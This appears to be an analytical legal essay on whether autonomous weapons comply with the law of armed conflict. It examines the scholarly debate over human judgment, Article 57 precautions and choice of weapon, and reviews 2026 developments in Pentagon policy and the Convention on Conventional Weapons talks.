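The legal scholar Markus Wagner argued that autonomous weapons take the soldier out of the decision "over a particular situation altogether", and that programmers would have to anticipate every decision the weapon might face. He concluded that armed forces could lawfully use the weapons only "in the rarest of circumstances". Schmitt and Thurnher called the underlying inference unfounded because people still make the value judgments, but in a different phase. Roorda replied that Wagner considered only a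 very narrow loop and ignored all the planning that precedes a launch.

Both replies show that people remain involved, but Wagner's complaint was about the particular situation. Wagner is right that when a weapon finds a lorry nobody knew about, no person has judged that lorry. The replies therefore succeed only if it is enough for a person to have judged lorries of that kind, in that area and at that time. That is probably enough in an empty desert but often will not be in a town, and Thurnher himself accepted in 2014 that the weapons could not lawfully be used on some complex battlefields.

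Mary Ellen O'Connell, another legal scholar, wanted a much stricter rule. Thurnher quotes her in note 61 as writing that a human being must make the ultimate decision to kill "at or very near the time of the lethal impact". He had already argued in 2013 and 2014 that an earlier human decision can satisfy the law if it is reasonable. Existing weapons support him, but only on timing. Schmitt and Thurnher mention a cruise missile with a range of up to 2,000 miles, which may strike long after the launch order. The person who launches one has usually chosen a specific target, however, and O'Connell's rule would be easier to defend if it required that choice instead of a decision near impact.

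Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti made a different argument in *The Obligation to Exercise Discretion in Warfare*, a 2016 book chapter. They hold that the law of armed conflict obliges an attacker to exercise discretion, and that discretion fixed in advance is arbitrary. Thurnher's references end in 2013, so he did not answer them. A cautious threshold would not satisfy them, because they object to deciding a case before it arises, even if the result does little harm. Settings that an operator keeps under review during the mission would partly meet their objection. Sari observes that most states do not regard autonomous weapons as unlawful in principle. This counts against Lieblich and Benvenisti's argument as a description of current law, but it doesn't show that advance decisions are as good as decisions made at the time.

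The most practical criticism comes from Amoroso and Tamburrini, members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts. *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* rejects the idea that commanders exercise enough control at the planning stage as too permissive. They consider it largely unhelpful for dynamic targeting and deeply problematic where civilians are present. They propose that a person should normally choose each target, with internationally agreed exceptions. In deliberate targeting, where people have chosen the targets during planning, a program could pick them out, but a person would have to approve each attack. Supervision with a veto might be enough for weapons that defend ships and bases against missiles. They would not allow a weapon to select and attack targets with no human involvement after activation.

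Thurnher's 2012 advice on counterinsurgencies and unlisted targets covers many of the same dangerous cases, but he left these choices to commanders, whereas Amoroso and Tamburrini want binding rules. Their distinction between deliberate and dynamic targeting improves on his general test of reasonableness because it identifies where planning provides the least information about the target. They also exclude full autonomy entirely, which is harder to justify for a tank formation in an empty desert, where someone has confirmed that there are no civilians and jamming may make approval impossible.

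### Software in the earlier phases

Thurnher and Roorda both assumed that humans carried out the earlier phases of the targeting cycle. By 2018, Ekelhof had noticed that autonomous technology was entering targeting mainly through military intelligence, and this use has since become central to how some armed forces fight. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a study for the London think tank RUSI, describes Israeli systems that store "banks" of targets before a war and use AI to track and update thousands of them. The United States uses the Maven Smart System to manage its targeting and automate some of it. By some reports, the United States carried out nearly 900 strikes in the first twelve hours of its attack on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, or about one every 48 seconds.

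These programs recommend and organise targets but do not fire at them, so they are not autonomous weapons. Sari finds that software now assists at every stage of target selection, although no existing system automates the whole process. In some cases the officer still has a real choice, and in others the officer can do little except confirm what the software proposes. One European general described a wish to identify 3,000 targets a day, or one every 29 seconds. Many teams can work at once, but giving each target the careful review that Roorda describes in phase 2 would require a very large staff at that rate.

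Targets in a bank can also go out of date, even if a pilot eventually drops the bomb. A building that was a headquarters when an analyst added it to the bank may be empty or full of refugees by the time war begins. Sari notes that, under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, it is not enough for a target to be on an approved list, and forces must keep reassessing it until they attack. Moving human judgment to an earlier phase is a safeguard only if the people working in that phase have the time and information to disagree with the software, and if somebody checks the target again before the strike.

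## Feasible precautions and the debate from 2016 to 2026

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify their targets and to take several other precautions to protect civilians. The 2016 chapter covers these precautions briefly, as the last of three targeting rules, and five of its 63 notes (51 to 55) concern them. Thurnher made them the subject of a 2018 chapter, *Feasible Precautions in Attack and Autonomous Weapons*, in the book *Dehumanization of Warfare*.

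### What changed between the two chapters

Thurnher reused much of the 2016 chapter in another published in 2018. Both abstracts cover the technology and its military benefits before turning to the law, and both confine the analysis to wars between states. The conclusions are nearly the same. Thurnher concluded in 2016 that the use of autonomous weapons "under many circumstances will be lawful", and in 2018 that it "will likely be deemed lawful". Most of the 56 notes in the later chapter repeat earlier ones. The later notes still quote the American and British denials of any plans for such weapons, and the latest event they give from the UN talks is the 2013 agreement to hold a meeting of experts.

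The main new source is the Pentagon's 2015 *Law of War Manual*, which Thurnher cites in four notes. It is a better guide than the Protocol to what American commanders consider binding. Thurnher writes in note 51 that the United States has disputed whether one provision is customary law, apparently the duty to choose the less dangerous of two targets. He also adds the duty to cancel an attack, in Article 57(2)(b). In 2016 his notes singled out only the duties to warn civilians and to choose weapons carefully.

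The abstract no longer mentions weapons law or the 2016 chapter's two themes, targeting doubt and subjectivity. The reference list no longer includes the critics Wagner, O'Connell and Jonathan Herbach. The new arrangement has one advantage, since Article 57 imposes duties, whereas "subjectivity" is only a feature of several rules. But the older problems remain, because verifying a target means reducing doubt about it, and deciding what is feasible is a value judgment.

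### The duties in Article 57

Schmitt and Thurnher define feasible as "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances at the time, given humanitarian and military considerations. The military considerations include whether the weapon, and any aircraft or people supporting it, would survive. An attacker must accept extra risk to protect civilians only if a reasonable attacker in the same position would.

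For verification, feasible precautions include using outside sensors as well as the weapon's own if they would measurably improve identification and the force can spare them. A commander might first send an unmanned aircraft to narrow down where the enemy is, so that the autonomous weapon searches an area with fewer civilians. The commander need not do so if the aircraft would run a high risk of being shot down for a small gain in certainty, or if it could save more civilians elsewhere. A weapon whose communications are jammed cannot receive the aircraft's data, so the outside check has to come before launch and starts to go out of date immediately.

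Attackers must also choose between targets. Schmitt and Thurnher conclude that a force may not send an autonomous weapon against electrical substations if cutting transmission lines would disrupt the enemy's command system equally well and endanger fewer civilians. The weapon doesn't have to be able to apply this rule, because the staff who choose the target can.

The duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be disproportionate is harder to carry out in advance. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, whether the new evidence comes from outside or from its own sensors. He accepts that nobody can call back a shell or some missiles after firing. A munition like the Israeli Harpy NG, however, can circle for up to nine hours. If the attack began at launch and the duty ended there,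 nothing that happened in those nine hours would require cancelling it. It makes more sense to apply the duty for as long as the weapon can still break off.

Article 57 also requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Schmitt and Thurnher list this duty but do not explain how it would apply. Someone who launches a searching weapon knows the area it will search but not when or where it will strike, so civilians who are warned can do little except leave the whole area.

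### Choosing between an autonomous weapon and a crewed one

Schmitt and Thurnher regard the choice of weapon as the key to the controversy. An attacker must use the available means that will harm civilians least without sacrificing military advantage. The law therefore forbids an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would probably do less collateral damage and is as likely to succeed without significant risk to its operator. In 2014 Thurnher added that the law may sometimes require an autonomous weapon because it would protect civilians better.

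The invented figures below show how the answer can change. A crewed aircraft and an autonomous weapon each have a nine in ten chance of destroying a missile launcher near a village.

| Situation (invented figures) | Expected civilian deaths, crewed aircraft | Expected civilian deaths, autonomous weapon | Risk of losing the crew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No air defences | 1 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | Autonomous weapon forbidden |
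| Strong air defences | 1 | 3 | 1 in 5 | Autonomous weapon allowed, if three deaths are not excessive |
| No air defences, better sensors on the autonomous weapon | 3 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Autonomous weapon required |

When air defences are strong, the autonomous weapon is lawful only because a reasonable commander could refuse to accept a one in five risk of losing the crew. If the force also has a remotely piloted aircraft that would cause one death, that reason no longer applies, because the aircraft has no crew on board. The commander would then need another reason to prefer the autonomous weapon, such as jamming that would make the remotely piloted aircraft likely to fail.

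Schmitt and Thurnher thought this rule should calm much of the fear about autonomous weapons. They also used it to argue against a ban, which in the last situation would force the commander to use the aircraft and accept two more expected deaths. That is a good argument against banning weapons that really are more discriminating. But the rule is an incomplete safeguard because it compares only readily available weapons. A force that had bought only autonomous weapons could use the one that causes three deaths, subject to proportionality, even if other armies had something better.

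The comparison also needs reliable estimates. Herbach argued in 2012 that armed forces should not field autonomous combat robots, because the prospects of avoiding civilian harm "could simply not be gauged in the feasibility calculation". Schmitt and Thurnher called this curious and wrote in a footnote that they disagreed with both his facts and his law, but they gave no reasons.

Herbach deserved a fuller answer. Suppose engineers have tested the autonomous weapon only in a desert, and its expected toll near the village could be anywhere from zero to eight deaths. The commander cannot tell whether it is better or worse than an aircraft that would cause three deaths. Without a better estimate, the commander should use the aircraft if that is practicable. But this objection to launching a poorly tested weapon near a village doesn't apply to a weapon with a long record against radars, or to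 one that the force uses where there are no civilians. It therefore cannot support Herbach's conclusion about the whole class.

### Jensen's claim that the law requires no human judgment

Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, goes further than Thurnher. He argues that Article 57 prescribes an analysis but does not require a human to perform it, so a machine may select and attack targets if it does the analysis properly. He relies partly on a 2019 speech by Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said that human control can help to implement the law but should not be "an end in itself". Greece and Germany, however, thought the law required some human control over selecting and attacking targets, while Britain thought human involvement in every detailed action might be neither practical nor desirable.

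Article 57 poses a difficulty for Jensen because it places the main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". He reads the phrase to include senior commanders and the people who develop and review the weapon, and concludes that there is no gap in accountability. At the conference that drafted the Protocol, the Swiss delegation worried that the same phrase would burden junior officers with duties that belonged to their superiors. Both readings assume that the duties fall on people. A commander may rely on a machine to verify a target, but only after judging that it can do so well enough in that place.

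Jensen is therefore probably right that Article 57 doesn't require a person to judge each individual target. His abstract extends the claim to decisions by autonomous systems "without meaningful human control", which the text supports less. He also quotes a practical objection from the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who doubts that software can learn what satisfies these rules. The software would need precisely labelled examples, and the rules are deliberately vague. Jensen treats this as a technological limitation to be dealt with in testing and legal review. But if lawyers disagree about the right answers, reviewers will have no agreed answers to test the weapon against.

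Thurnher avoids much of this difficulty by leaving the value judgments to people. His position depends on those people making good judgments beforehand, whereas Jensen's depends on how well the machine performs the analysis.

### Must a machine do better than a human?

Schmitt and Thurnher are right that the law holds machines and soldiers to the same standard. But the choice-of-weapon rule can demand more than average human performance. If the available crewed aircraft would cause one death, using an autonomous weapon that would cause three is unlawful, even if many pilots would have done no better. Jensen wants the "best application possible" of the law rather than the best "humanly possible". This would raise the standard whenever machines outperformed people.

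Wood (2026), by contrast, argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that the law binds combatants and not their equipment. A rifle cannot distinguish a soldier from a civilian either, and nobody considers it unlawful for that reason. The law's demands on combatants vary with the information they can reasonably obtain. An infantryman clearing a trench may be able to see that an enemy is too badly wounded to fight, while the pilot of a fast jet usually cannot. On this view, the care required in using an autonomous weapon depends partly on its sensors and its distance from the target.

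Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians inside and an office building next door. He supposes that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. A precision-guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small autonomous drone would find the soldiers by their uniforms but would also kill three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that the attacker is not permitted to use the bomb, since the drone would achieve the same result with fewer civilian deaths.

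The drone kills fewer civilians than the bomb, but the deaths are not obviously alike. The bomb kills civilians because they are near the target, while the drone kills them because it has selected them as targets. Wood replies that the drone is not an agent and cannot "attack" anyone in the legal sense. In his view, the only attack is the combatant's attack on the command centre.

This reply could set a lower standard for machines than for people. If a commander sent in soldiers known to shoot anyone holding a mop, few lawyers would accept that the command centre was the only target. The duty to verify would apply to each person the soldiers aimed at. Wood's conclusion is more convincing if the bomb and the drone are the only practicable choices. If a remote operator could check each target through the drone's camera, the choice-of-weapon rule would require that check, and the fully autonomous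 attack would be unlawful.

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons may follow the law better than people do. They still object to these weapons because the law of armed conflict permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them. A soldier can decide not to shoot a sleeping enemy. An autonomous weapon, they argue, would systematically use as much force as the law allows, and they consider the human freedom to hold back essential to dignity and to humanity in war.

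Thurnher has a partial answer, because commanders can set limits stricter than the law, as they already do in rules of engagement. A commander could program the weapon to spare anyone lying still. That would not allow for mercy in cases nobody foresaw, but neither does artillery when the gunners cannot see whom they are shelling. Shany and Shereshevsky find some support for their position in the general principles of the law of armed conflict and more in human rights law. Their argument is stronger as a reason for a new rule than as an account of the present one. It also shows that Thurnher's comparison between humans and machines settles little, because a machine could obey the law as well as a soldier does and still lack something that people value in the soldier.

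### Policy, talks and weapons in December 2026

The definitions in the Pentagon's 2023 directive were apparently still in use in the summer of 2026. That July, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating them. The department was pushing to put AI into weapons at the time, and people disagreed about what "autonomous weapons" meant.

Military organisation was changing faster. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Peniston (2026) reported in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* that it would be the twelfth combatant command, one of the large headquarters that direct American operations. The command was still a proposal in early December, when Vincent (2026) described new guidance on setting it up in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous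 Warfare Command*.

A group of governmental experts has been working on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Conventional Weapons since 2016. Before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that a failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. On 18 November, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control.

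The convention works by consensus, so even 98 states could not start negotiations. On 20 November the conference decided that the experts should keep drafting rules until 2028, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). States did not agree to negotiate a new protocol and left the experts to recommend whether the rules should be binding.

Armed forces already use weapons that select their own targets. Wood lists ships' missile defences, missiles that home in on radars, some anti-tank weapons and many loitering munitions. He notes that most autonomous weapons now in use or development are for attacking equipment rather than people. He also reports broad use of "increasingly autonomous" systems in the war in Ukraine. That phrase can include systems that help an operator without choosing a target, so this use is weaker evidence of weapons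 selecting their own targets than the use of radar-seeking missiles.

These developments have overtaken several of Thurnher's factual premises. The 2016 chapter presents autonomous weapons as something that "may become a reality in the not-so-distant future". That was already doubtful, because the Harpy fits the Pentagon's definition, and it is plainly out of date now. Schmitt and Thurnher's 2013 argument that a ban would be premature, because no fully autonomous weapon had moved beyond the design stage, is also out of date. The American statement that there were no plans for such weapons, apart from human-supervised ones, no longer fits now that the Pentagon is planning a command for autonomous warfare, although "autonomous" may also refer to craft that merely steer themselves. The campaign for what the chapter calls a "pre-emptive" ban has become a campaign to restrict weapons that some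 armed forces already own.
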